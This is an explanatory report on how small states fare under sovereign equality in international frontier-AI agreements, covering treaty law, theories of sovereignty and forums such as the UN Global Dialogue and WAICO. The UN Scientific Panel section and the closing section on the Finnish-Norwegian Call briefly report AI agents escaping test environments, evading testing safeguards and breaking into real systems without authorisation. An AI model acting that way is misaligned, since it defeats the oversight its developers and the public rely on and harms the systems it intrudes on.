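# Small states in international agreements on frontier AI: legal equality and the capacity to verify and benefit

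## What is a small state, and what is a frontier AI agreement?

International law treats states as equals, a principle called sovereign equality. Tuvalu, a Pacific country of roughly ten thousand people, has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, as do India and the United States, and none of the three is bound by a treaty duty it has not accepted. Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is much less equal. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and most other governments can neither build them nor examine them closely. Governments are now discussing international rules for these systems. If the talks produce a treaty, states with equal rights but very unequal abilities will sign it, and a small state will want to know what it could do under the treaty.

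### Two ways to measure smallness

Small states are usually defined by population. In 1992 Singapore, Barbados and Cabo Verde founded the Forum of Small States, an informal grouping of UN members that meets several times a year and that Singapore has chaired ever since. According to *Small States*, by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Forum has 108 members, more than half of the UN's 193, from every region and level of development. Members originally had to have fewer than ten million people, though Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that some have since outgrown the limit. The membership list in the Singapore Cooperation Programme's *"FOSS for Good" Technical Assistance Package*, which dates from about 2022, includes Zambia, with about twenty million people, but not Tuvalu or Kiribati. Because states choose whether to join,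 the Forum's list is only a guide to which states count as small.

The World Bank draws its line much lower. Its *Small States and Small States Forum Members* (2024) classes Iceland, Kiribati and Tuvalu as small states but leaves out Lesotho, Botswana and Jamaica, which have between two and three million people each. Any cut-off is a convenience, and a country can cross it without growing or shrinking. When the Bank changed its method of estimating population, Bahrain lost its place on the list and Trinidad and Tobago gained one.

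The other measure is relative power, by which a state is small if it cannot protect its interests against stronger states by its own means, whatever its population. Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng (2024) use both measures in *Small States and the Multilateral System*. They describe the Forum's members as having populations "near or under 10 million", and they explain small states' attachment to international law by their limited military and economic power. Small populations and limited power often go together, but Norway and Switzerland have more money and influence than many countries several times their size. The same paper cites Ukraine, with nearly 40 million people, as proof that a larger state can be just as exposed when a stronger neighbour ignores the law.

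The two definitions give very different results in AI. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that two countries and a limited number of companies can turn AI into a weapon, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If power over AI is the test, Germany, Brazil and Tuvalu are all small, even though they differ greatly in how many officials they can send to a negotiation. So "small state" here means a state with fewer than about ten million people, rich or poor. The United States and China are the "leading powers", and all other states fall in between.

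### Smallness, poverty and weak administration

Population matters because much of the work of government does not shrink with the number of citizens. A country of fifty thousand people that joins a treaty has to read the same drafts, file the same kind of report and understand the same technology as a country of fifty million, but it has far fewer people who could do that work. This problem is distinct from poverty, which is a shortage of money and can affect a country of any size. It is also distinct from weak administration, where a government may have the officials and even the budget but lacks the legal powers, training or continuity to get things done.

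Singapore, with about six million people, is rich and has skilled regulators. Its size mainly limits its home market and its influence with larger states. Iceland is also rich, and the World Bank does not class it as a borrower from either of its two main lending arms, but it has fewer than 400,000 people to draw on for staff. Lesotho has around six times as many people as Iceland, but it remains within the Bank's lending system and has much less money to train and keep specialists. Tuvalu is also a borrower and has only the population of a small town, so it is short of both money and people. None of this proves that Lesotho or Tuvalu is badly run, because an office of three competent people may be small and poor without being weak.

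Nigeria has more than 200 million people, a market that foreign companies want, and a diplomatic service that no small island could staff, but it has no company at the AI frontier. Most states, including large ones, lack frontier AI, so a small state's size is probably not the reason it has none.

The difficulties small states report with AI stem partly from population and partly from wealth. Singapore asked the Forum's members about these difficulties. The *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), compiled by Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, and Rwanda's technology ministry, sorts their answers into four groups: funding, small domestic markets, access to data, and expertise. Only the small market follows directly from population. Funding depends mostly on wealth, and expertise depends on both. Estonia's economics ministry added that small states often lack high-performance computing, which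 is true of Estonia even though its government is one of the most digital in the world. A Libyan official quoted in the playbook saw a wide disparity among small countries and attributed it to finance, experience and culture.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Several small states can share a team of specialists to make up for their size, and a fund can pay for the team if they are poor. Neither measure will help much if a government's officials have no legal right to demand documents from companies.

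### Frontier AI, compute and model evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" distinguishes them from software with a single job, such as reading X-rays. One frontier system can write programs, answer scientific questions and operate other software. A system at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years, so a treaty with a fixed technical threshold would soon be out of date. For now, the frontier lies in the United States and China. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, in The Brussels Times, describes the industry's quarrel over whether to slow down, and the companies it names (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta) are all American. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington chose to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"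 with China's government in September 2026.

Compute is the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Developers train a system by passing enormous amounts of data through the chips and adjusting billions of numerical settings until it performs well. The finished system also needs chips for every answer it gives. Compute is therefore a physical bottleneck, and governments treat it as one. The US restricts which chips China may buy, and the Nvidia H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who is not a neutral judge, thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". The leading powers are plainly competing over hardware that almost no small state can make.

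Model evaluation means testing an AI system for its capabilities, its risks and the strength of its safeguards. To measure a capability, testers might ask the system to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software, and count how often it succeeds. To measure the safeguards, they try to persuade it to help with something its developer has trained it to refuse. Success proves that the system can do what the testers asked, but failure doesn't prove that it can't, because better-equipped testers might have succeeded. Testers who can use only the public version also learn little about what the system would do with its safeguards removed. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, Washington and Beijing plan to exchange their practices for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether anyone else will see the results.

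### How a treaty binds

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union, shows most of the stages a treaty goes through. Governments first negotiate and adopt a text, and states then sign it. Signing announces support for the treaty but does not yet make the state a party, meaning a state bound by the treaty's duties once they take effect. However, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

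Ratification is a state's final consent to an agreement. It usually follows some procedure at home, and Portfolio mentions parliamentary votes, consultations between ministries, legal reviews and new domestic rules. A large foreign ministry has a department for this, while in a very small one the lawyer responsible may also be handling fisheries and tax treaties.

A treaty with many members rarely enters into force after only one state ratifies it. According to the legal news site LexBlog, the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the organisation's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* recorded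 one ratification, by the European Union.

Fourteen of those 21 signatories are members of the Forum of Small States. Four more ratifications would bring the convention into force, and Iceland, Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, with fewer than 600,000 people between them, could supply all four. Under legal equality, San Marino's ratification counts as much as the United Kingdom's. But a treaty binds only those who consent to it, so the four would create duties for themselves and the EU, but not for the United States, which has signed without ratifying, or for China, which has not signed.

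A treaty between two states is simpler. Germany and the United Kingdom signed a friendship treaty in July 2025 that covers AI among many other fields, and it took effect on 8 October 2026 when their leaders exchanged ratifications, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026).

States can also leave a treaty, usually after giving notice. Russia joined the European convention against torture in 1998 and withdrew on 1 November 2026. UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture* reports that Russian authorities had already refused to cooperate with the committee that inspects prisons under the convention, and that the withdrawal ended the committee's mandate on Russian territory. An inspection right in an AI treaty would also last only as long as the inspected state remained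 a party.

### Treaties, declarations and networks

Much of what the news calls an AI agreement is not a treaty. A political declaration, for example, is a public statement of intent. Leaders can sign it quickly and without parliamentary approval, and a signatory that ignores it breaks no international law. Companies can sign too. By President Macron's count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security by November 2026, dpa-AFX reported.

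A technical network is looser still. Officials or scientists from several countries compare methods and share what they have learned, without making commitments to one another about conduct. The Digital Forum of Small States, which produced the AI playbook, works this way.

An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to its practical effect. In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that access to markets should be conditional on accepting the Paris principles. If the EU did this, a non-binding declaration could constrain a developer more than a ratified treaty with soft duties. Legal form still matters to a small state because a treaty gives it a legal claim against another party that breaches it, while a much larger country can ignore a complaint based on a declaration with little consequence.

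### Is there a binding agreement on frontier AI?

As of late November 2026, no binding international agreement specific to frontier AI exists. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, but it is not yet in force and covers AI in general. According to its preamble, the convention is meant to set "common general principles and rules" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI but expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Such exemptions would leave a serious gap, since private companies build most frontier systems. The word "exemption" may be slightly too strong, because each party must still address the risks that private actors create, though it may choose how. Norway has declared that it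 will apply the convention's principles to private actors in full, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures".

Everything else is a proposal, a conversation or a spoken understanding. Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in his September speech to the General Assembly (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The Barbados summit ended with a call for states to begin discussions. In Geneva, states agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, without committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

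The leading powers' own arrangement is even lighter. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but no written statement from the talks included the point, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Any analysis of a frontier AI treaty therefore has to rely on proposals and the record of other treaties, and the plans could change quickly.

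### Three invented states

This report uses three invented countries as examples because real ones differ in too many ways at once. State A is a rich city-state with skilled regulators. State B has a cool climate and cheap electricity, and foreign companies own large data centres there. State C is a poor island state whose government employs three digital officials, who handle everything from the tax website to cyberattacks. Each state has one vote and fewer than ten million people, and none has a company that can train a frontier system.

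If all three joined a treaty on frontier AI, they would want to help write its rules and have some way to check whether the United States and China were following them. They would have duties of their own, perhaps including control over any data centres they host. They would also need to regulate systems built abroad that their citizens use every day, and they would hope for a share of the benefits.

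State A can send a good negotiator and read a technical report critically, but it has no right to inspect a data centre in Texas. State B has thousands of advanced chips on its soil but may have no official who knows what they are computing. State C may need the benefits most, but its first annual report under the treaty would have to be written by the same three people who are trying to keep its tax website running.

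## What does legal equality give a state, and what does it leave out?

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant" and that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. He reasoned that people are naturally equal in their rights, so nations, which consist of people and live side by side with no ruler above them, are equal too. Whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for any other, regardless of strength.

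Vattel also drew some conclusions from this that are unwelcome to a weak nation. If every nation is free, none may inspect or regulate another's conduct, even bad conduct, unless that conduct infringes a "perfect" right, which is one the holder may enforce by compulsion. Nations do owe one another help, but each decides whether it can give help without neglecting its own people. A nation in need therefore has only an "imperfect" right, which Vattel defined as a right to ask. On these principles, a small state could not insist on inspecting an American data centre, and it could request the use of the systems trained there but not demand it. A treaty could change both, because a state that has promised inspection or access is no longer free to decide whether to grant it.

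Stirk, in *The Westphalian model and sovereign equality*, finds no principle of sovereign equality in the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, although popular histories often trace it there. He dates the habit of linking the two to the late nineteenth century. Practice also lagged behind theory. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020), in *Sovereign Equality*, recount how the abbé Grégoire twice failed to persuade France's revolutionary Convention to declare all peoples independent and sovereign. The German jurist Georg Friedrich von Martens thought the project hopeless, since San Marino's envoy would never be the equal of France's ambassador. Vattel applied equality mainly to Europeans and called the Ottomans a "savage nation".

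The United Nations is "based on the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members", under Article 2(1) of its 1945 Charter. *A political theory of state equality* (Green, 2023) interprets this as equality before the law and an equal capacity to acquire rights, enter into transactions and perform legal acts. States with an equal capacity for rights can still have different rights. Lesotho is Iceland's legal equal, but it has no fishing zone because it has no coast.

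This kind of equality has practical uses. Green mentions votes in the UN and strategic lawsuits. Nauru, with about ten thousand people, sued Australia over land that phosphate miners had ruined while Australia administered the island. In 1992 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected most of Australia's attempts to stop the case, and Australia settled the next year. In 2014 the Court ordered Australia to seal documents that its agents had taken from the Canberra office of a lawyer for Timor-Leste, a country of just over a million people. The judges thought a state's right to confidential legal advice might follow from sovereign equality.

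The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s, and China has none in force. A small state probably could not sue either of them over a frontier AI treaty unless the treaty contained a clause allowing it.

### Which kind of equality does the veto breach?

The UN Charter includes the principle of equality among states but makes a large exception for the great powers. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the great powers wanted a privileged position in the new organisation, while the middle and smaller powers wanted equality. Simpson (2004), in *The Great Powers, sovereign equality and the making of the United Nations*, describes how the conference legitimised the great powers' privilege despite the anxieties of the weaker states. The book containing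 this chapter, *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, divides sovereign equality into three kinds. Formal equality is equality before the law, above all in court. Legislative equality is equality in making the law, so that a rule binds a state only with its consent and no state's vote outweighs another's. Existential equality is a state's right to exist and to choose its own form of government.

The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Except on procedural matters, it can adopt a decision only if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. All UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

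The plainest breach is of legislative equality. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that Tuvalu must apply, though Tuvalu has never sat on it, but it can impose nothing on France against France's will because France has a veto. This arrangement is unequal even though, as a defender of the veto can point out, Tuvalu accepted it when it joined the UN. The other members cannot remove the veto on their own, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter. In a review essay on Council reform, Chesterman (2025) describes even modest procedural proposals running up against the entrenched position of the five.

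Formal equality allows a small state to win a case against a powerful one, but the small state may be unable to get the judgment enforced. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua, which then had fewer than five million people, in its case against the United States over American support for armed rebels. The judges also upheld a state's freedom to choose its political, social and economic system, which is part of existential equality. Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, but the United States vetoed the resolution.

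The veto also makes existential equality safer for some states than for others. *The Unequal Equality of Sovereigns* (Parfitt, 2013) discusses Libya, which had about six million people in 2011. The Security Council authorised force to protect Libyan civilians, and the intervention led by France, Britain and the United States ended in the government's overthrow. The Council could never have authorised the same action against any of those three states, because each holds a veto.

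Simpson calls this kind of arrangement "legalised hegemony". In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux* he defines it as rule by a powerful elite of states that treat one another as rough equals, and whose superior status the minor powers recognise as a political fact that brings constitutional privileges and duties. Koechler (2020), in *The Dual Face of Sovereignty*, thinks the Council's coercive powers directly contradict Article 2(1). The usual defence is that the privilege came with responsibilities. Morris, in *From 'Peace by Dictation' to International Organisation*, traces how American, British and Soviet planners moved from a peace dictated by the great powers to one that gave those powers special responsibilities but included all the allies. The smaller states probably did better under that bargain than they would have under a dictated peace. The leading AI powers could propose something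 similar, and its legitimacy would depend partly on what they offered other states.

### Independence as a right

The veto makes states unequal in law. The Canadian political scientist Robert Jackson examined the opposite case, in which states have equal rights but very unequal governments. He set out his argument in *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* (1987) and developed it in a book whose first chapter is *States and Quasi-States* (1990).

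He begins by explaining that a territory once needed a working government to become a state. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, for example, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. A ruler who could not hold a territory together risked losing it to a neighbour or an empire, and colonial powers justified denying colonised peoples independence by claiming they were not ready for it.

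Decolonisation removed the test by entitling colonies to become states whether or not they had administrations that could run them. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a lack of political, economic or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Dozens of colonies became states within a few years, with the same external rights as France or Japan.

Jackson calls a state's legal right to be free from outside interference "negative sovereignty". "Positive sovereignty" is the government's ability to govern and to provide public goods, such as courts, roads and clinics. In his view, most former colonies, particularly in Africa, were "quasi-states" that had negative sovereignty but little positive sovereignty. Their institutions could not restrain officeholders or outlast them.

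In an earlier century, stronger neighbours might have absorbed many of them. Jackson argues that they survive because other states now uphold them, partly by not intervening and partly by sending aid, which a country's weakness now entitles it to receive. In 1964 African governments pledged to respect the borders they had inherited at independence. Jackson concluded that the rules of sovereignty "arguably favor the weak", and that law and morality can sometimes operate independently of power.

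Jackson argues that international society can easily enfranchise a state but has great difficulty empowering one, because state-building is a slow, domestic process. In a note to his 1987 article, he separates entitlement, a matter of right, from empowerment, a matter of capability. Sovereignty makes empowerment possible but does not guarantee it. A state can be entitled to vote on an AI treaty but lack part of the capability it needs, such as an official who can tell whether the draft would work.

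None of this depends on population. Jackson is writing about weak administration, which he often treats together with poverty, and not about small states. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was one of the largest countries in Africa, yet his notes cite an article titled "Zaire: Is There a State?" Barbados, with about a quarter of a million people, was never a plausible quasi-state.

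Jackson's theory of negative sovereignty holds up as a claim that modern rules preserve states, but those rules have been much less reliable at preserving governments. In 1983 the United States invaded Grenada, an island of roughly 100,000 people. Jackson responds to this case by noting that neighbouring Caribbean states had asked for the invasion and that most of the world, including many NATO members, condemned it. The condemnation did not help the Grenadian regime, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution deploring the invasion. Still, nobody annexed Grenada, and it kept its seat at the UN.

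Timor-Leste's case shows that a state needs some capacity even to use its negative sovereignty. The seized documents concerned an allegation that Australian agents had bugged Timor-Leste's cabinet offices during negotiations over oil and gas. Timor-Leste had a right to be free from such interference, but it might never have known it had a complaint if a former Australian intelligence officer had not disclosed the alleged bugging.

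### Krasner's four meanings of sovereignty

"Positive sovereignty" covers a great deal, from running schools to controlling a border. The American political scientist Stephen Krasner made finer distinctions, and E-IR's *Reclaiming Sovereignty* lists his four categories. Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority inside its territory and its ability to exercise that authority effectively. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border, such as goods, people, money and information. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which lets a country sign treaties and take a seat at the UN. Westphalian sovereignty means that no outside authority has a role in the government's decisions. In Krasner's view, a state can have any of these without the others.

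A state without AI capacity keeps its international legal sovereignty, since no government withdraws recognition from a country for lacking chips. The gap is most obvious in interdependence sovereignty, a state's control over what crosses its borders. A chatbot running in Virginia can answer a student in Tuvalu without any border check, and a government that cannot test the chatbot does not know what it is letting in. The government may be able to block the service, which requires control over the network but no frontier AI. Deciding sensibly whether to block it requires technical knowledge, which is scarcer than network control.

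Domestic sovereignty can weaken in less visible ways. If a tax office uses a foreign AI system to choose which citizens to audit, and no official can explain or check the choices, the government still has authority over the audits but little control over them.

Westphalian sovereignty is harder to judge. Buying access to a foreign AI system does not by itself mean submitting to a foreign authority, any more than buying foreign aircraft does. It would come closer to submission if the supplier's home government could order the service shut off and used that threat to dictate policy. Treaty inspections also admit outsiders to a state's affairs, but the state uses its legal sovereignty to invite them in. So when a company sells "sovereign AI", a buyer might reasonably ask which of Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty it is offering.

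### Whose standard is it?

According to the publisher's description of Jackson's *Quasi-States* (1993), positive sovereignty emerged in Europe along with the modern state. Postcolonial critics object that he treated Europe's history as a neutral test for every other continent. Parfitt develops this objection through the history of legal recognition. Lawyers modelled the criteria for statehood on how "original" states such as Britain, France and Spain saw themselves, which made those states "standard-setters". Later states were "standard-takers", admitted on condition that they reformed to fit that picture. Sovereign equality as it operates in practice may permit others to intervene and correct a standard-taker that falls short. Parfitt counts the quasi-state among the ideas that make such intervention look like a rescue.

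The objection also concerns causes. By most counts the Belgian Congo, later Zaire, became independent in 1960 with fewer than thirty university graduates. Belgium had chosen not to train more, so it is odd to call the resulting administration a local failing. States that were not under colonial rule faced other kinds of outside control. Zülâl Muslu's *Sovereignty and Legal Transformation* (2026), on the legal-history blog ant.e, gives the example of the Algeciras Conference of 1906, which recognised the Sultan of Morocco's sovereignty while extending European supervision of his finances. Between the world wars, foreign powers gave up their legal privileges in China on condition that it open itself to foreign trade and residence. In both countries recognition came with constraints, which does not fit well with Jackson's picture of legal recognition protecting a weak government.

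New states also tried to change the economic rules. While the UN was drafting its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, developing countries wanted the section on sovereign equality to include a state's right to dispose freely of its natural resources. Western representatives preferred to speak of "juridical equality", and Koskenniemi and Kari report that the developing countries failed. If the rules of sovereignty favoured weak states, they helped them survive and keep their borders much more than they helped them become wealthier.

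Jackson can answer some of these criticisms. A village without a clinic needs one, whoever is to blame, and people in Kinshasa want working courts as much as people in Brussels do. Jackson also writes that the former colonies received independence "without possessing freedom", and he justifies aid on that ground, so he was hardly claiming that they had started on equal terms with other states. His account does not license intervention either, because it describes rules under which a state keeps its sovereignty however badly it governs. The overthrow of Libya's government departed from those rules as he describes them.

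These replies adequately defend the distinction between a right and the ability to use it, but they give weaker support to his claim that state-building is a domestic process. If foreign rule and foreign creditors helped weaken a government, changes outside the country could help strengthen it, and a treaty might be one of them.

Parfitt's worry about standard-takers applies directly to AI. Negotiators could define "adequate oversight" as what the United States or the United Kingdom already has: a testing institute, a licensing office and a staff of engineers. State C, the poor island with three digital officials, would fail that standard even though it hosts no large data centre and threatens nobody. Other parties might then treat its shortage of staff as bad faith.

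### Do states have a claim to positive sovereignty?

If rights without capacity are worth so little, perhaps states can also claim some capacity. Miriam Ronzoni makes most of the argument for this in *Two conceptions of state sovereignty and their implications for global institutional design* (2012). She argues against liberals who value national self-determination and suspect that strong global institutions would destroy it.

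Ronzoni and her opponents agree that states' sovereignty and peoples' self-determination matter morally, but she argues that her opponents understand sovereignty too narrowly, as freedom from interference. A government that nobody interferes with may still have no real options. She therefore wants more attention to positive sovereignty, which she defines as the capacity to maintain internal problem-solving abilities and to make "meaningful discretionary choices on a range of national issues". Jackson's version is about whether a government can deliver services, while hers also covers whether it has anything left to decide.

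Ronzoni's next premise is that under present political and economic conditions, states cannot secure this capacity separately. Tax competition is a common example. A country has the legal right to tax company profits at 30 per cent, but if its neighbours charge 10 per cent, companies may leave and the tax will then raise little money. She concludes that only supranational institutions with limited but significant sovereign powers can allow states to exercise their sovereignty meaningfully. People who care about self-determination should therefore want such institutions.

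Respect for self-determination supports a claim only if peoples also owe each other the conditions that make self-determination possible. Someone who accepts only a duty of non-interference will reject that premise. For Vattel, a poor nation's need gives it a right to ask, and the rich nation judges the request. An institution with sovereign powers would take some of that judgment away from the rich nation, so there is good reason to expect the leading powers to resist it. A small state might hesitate too, since the institution could also overrule it.

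The tax example has a parallel in AI. A government may be legally free to choose any AI policy while its schools and hospitals can choose only among a few foreign products, on terms the government had no part in setting. That is a real loss of choice. Ronzoni's claim that only a supranational institution could repair such a loss looks too strong here, because a group of neighbours that bargains jointly with suppliers might recover some choice without giving anyone sovereign powers.

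No state can do everything for itself, so the argument also needs a threshold for how much capacity is enough. Iceland has no army, but it conducts a defence policy through NATO. Similarly, a state can govern itself without training a frontier model, provided it knows enough to refuse one or to accept one on conditions it can check. This threshold applies to states of any population, and Nigeria's claim to help in reaching it looks at least as good as Iceland's.

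### Singapore and the problem with a single scale

Singapore joined the UN in 1965, a few weeks after it separated from Malaysia. The former British colony had little land and almost no natural resources, and many observers doubted it would last. Its government built housing, schools, courts and one of the world's busiest ports. In Jackson's terms, it used its entitlement to build positive sovereignty, and few states today have more of it. Yet Singapore has no frontier AI company and depends on systems that foreign companies build.

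Jackson's scheme does not classify this combination well. If frontier AI is one of the public goods that a government ought to provide, Singapore becomes a quasi-state, as do Germany and Brazil. The term then covers almost every country except the United States and China, so it does little to distinguish between countries. If frontier AI is not one of those goods, Singapore has full positive sovereignty, and the scheme does not capture its dependence on foreign developers.

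Positive sovereignty has to be judged function by function rather than as a single quantity, because a state may be able to do some things and not others. Singapore can help to draft a treaty, and its foreign minister has already proposed one. It has the staff and legal powers to supervise companies with offices in the city. It can also pay good engineers to test an AI system, though what they learn will depend on how much access the developer gives them. Finding an undeclared training run in Nevada or Inner Mongolia is harder, because it requires intelligence sources or inspection rights, and money alone is not enough to obtain inspection rights.

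By this standard, even State C has some capacity. Its three officials may be able to decide whether the tax website should have a chatbot, especially if they can borrow an engineer for a week.

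## How much say do small states have in AI negotiations today?

Until recently, most governments took no part in international talks on AI. In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. They included the OECD's AI principles, the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention. The G7 members had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

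*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) still says that 118 countries "remain excluded" from international AI initiatives, but that figure is out of date. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members. That month China also founded an AI organisation whose first signatories included Laos and Lesotho. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

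Since 2024 small states have attended many more meetings on AI and gained some influence over the texts, but evidence that they have changed the conduct of the United States or China is much harder to find. Attendance is easy to count but is a poor measure of influence, because diplomats may attend a meeting without changing its text, and the leading powers may ignore a text that small states helped write.

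### Who gets in, and who decides?

| Forum | Who may take part | Who decides | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, plus companies, academics and civil society | Nobody, because delegates do not negotiate | Two days of discussion; next meeting in May 2027 |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | The experts | Reports and briefs |
| UN Security Council | 15 members; other states by invitation | Nine votes with no veto | A briefing on frontier AI |
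| Council of Europe AI convention | States that helped to draft it; later, others by invitation | The parties | A treaty with one ratification, not in force |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | States that sign and ratify its founding agreement | Its Council | 38 founding members; China ratified first |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | The same two governments | A narrow deal on AI incidents |

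Costa Rica and Spain ran the negotiations for the August 2025 General Assembly resolution that created both the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia then co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Small states have therefore had a large part in organising the UN's work on AI. But Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", where participants exchange practices and discuss the panel's reports. Its chairs can therefore influence the agenda but cannot steer delegates towards a binding text. The UN also gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions, and a poor state can't assume that anyone will pay for its expert's flight.

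The February 2026 vote to appoint the Scientific Panel better shows what legal equality can do. The General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had one vote, the same as Tuvalu. But the panel's job is to supply evidence, and it cannot tell any developer what to do. In September it published an account of how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The account helped governments that had no one of their own to investigate the incident.

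The Security Council is much more exclusive, with only fifteen members. France used its turn as president to convene a ministerial briefing on 23 September, the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Five of the Council's members in 2026 have fewer than ten million people (Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia, Liberia and Panama), and all five hold temporary seats without a veto.

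Small European states have more say in the Council of Europe, where they helped to draft the AI convention and where a handful of them could bring it into force. A state that took no part in the drafting, such as Tuvalu, can join only after the convention takes effect, and only by an invitation that any existing party can block. The convention's preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the same values, but the accession procedure is less open than that wording suggests.

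The US–China dialogue excludes all other states. Small states have no right even to see the agenda, though they have a large stake in the talks. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said he was glad that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in September. He called their relationship a truce and said it affects war, trade and supply chains for everyone else.

### An AI organisation in Shanghai

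China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as quoted in KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

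*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists all the signatories. It comes from Supercar Blondie, a motoring and technology site and an unusual source for diplomatic records, but the list is consistent with the regional totals in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Seven of the 29 clearly have fewer than ten million people: Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Oman and Serbia. The list also includes "Congo", which would be an eighth if it means the Republic of the Congo rather than the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo. Cuba's population is close to ten million.

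Eight more countries, including Brunei, Dominica, Georgia and Togo, signed at the end of July, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. Small states then made up about a third of the signatories, a lower share than in the UN. Brunei and Togo sent ministers to sign, while Dominica, which has about 70,000 people, had its ambassador in Beijing sign. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China's foreign ministry announced that China had been the first to ratify.

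How much influence a vote in this organisation gives a state depends on the organisation's rules. The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) explains that the agreement provides for only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and may admit observers, and the Secretariat carries out the decisions, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Lesotho would want to know whether the Council decides by consensus or by majority, whether every vote counts equally, and who pays the staff. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank CEIAS, writes that little is known about how the organisation will function or be funded. If one member pays for most of the work, equal votes in the Council may not give the others much control over it.

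WAICO's stated functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). They do not include inspecting frontier developers. Many members may care more about practical help, since Xi has promised training for developing countries. Joining could make sense for them even if they expect no influence over China's laboratories.

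### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

Finland and Norway each have about 5.6 million people and no company developing frontier AI. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the two countries launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published. The signatories warned that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted stronger oversight that would not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

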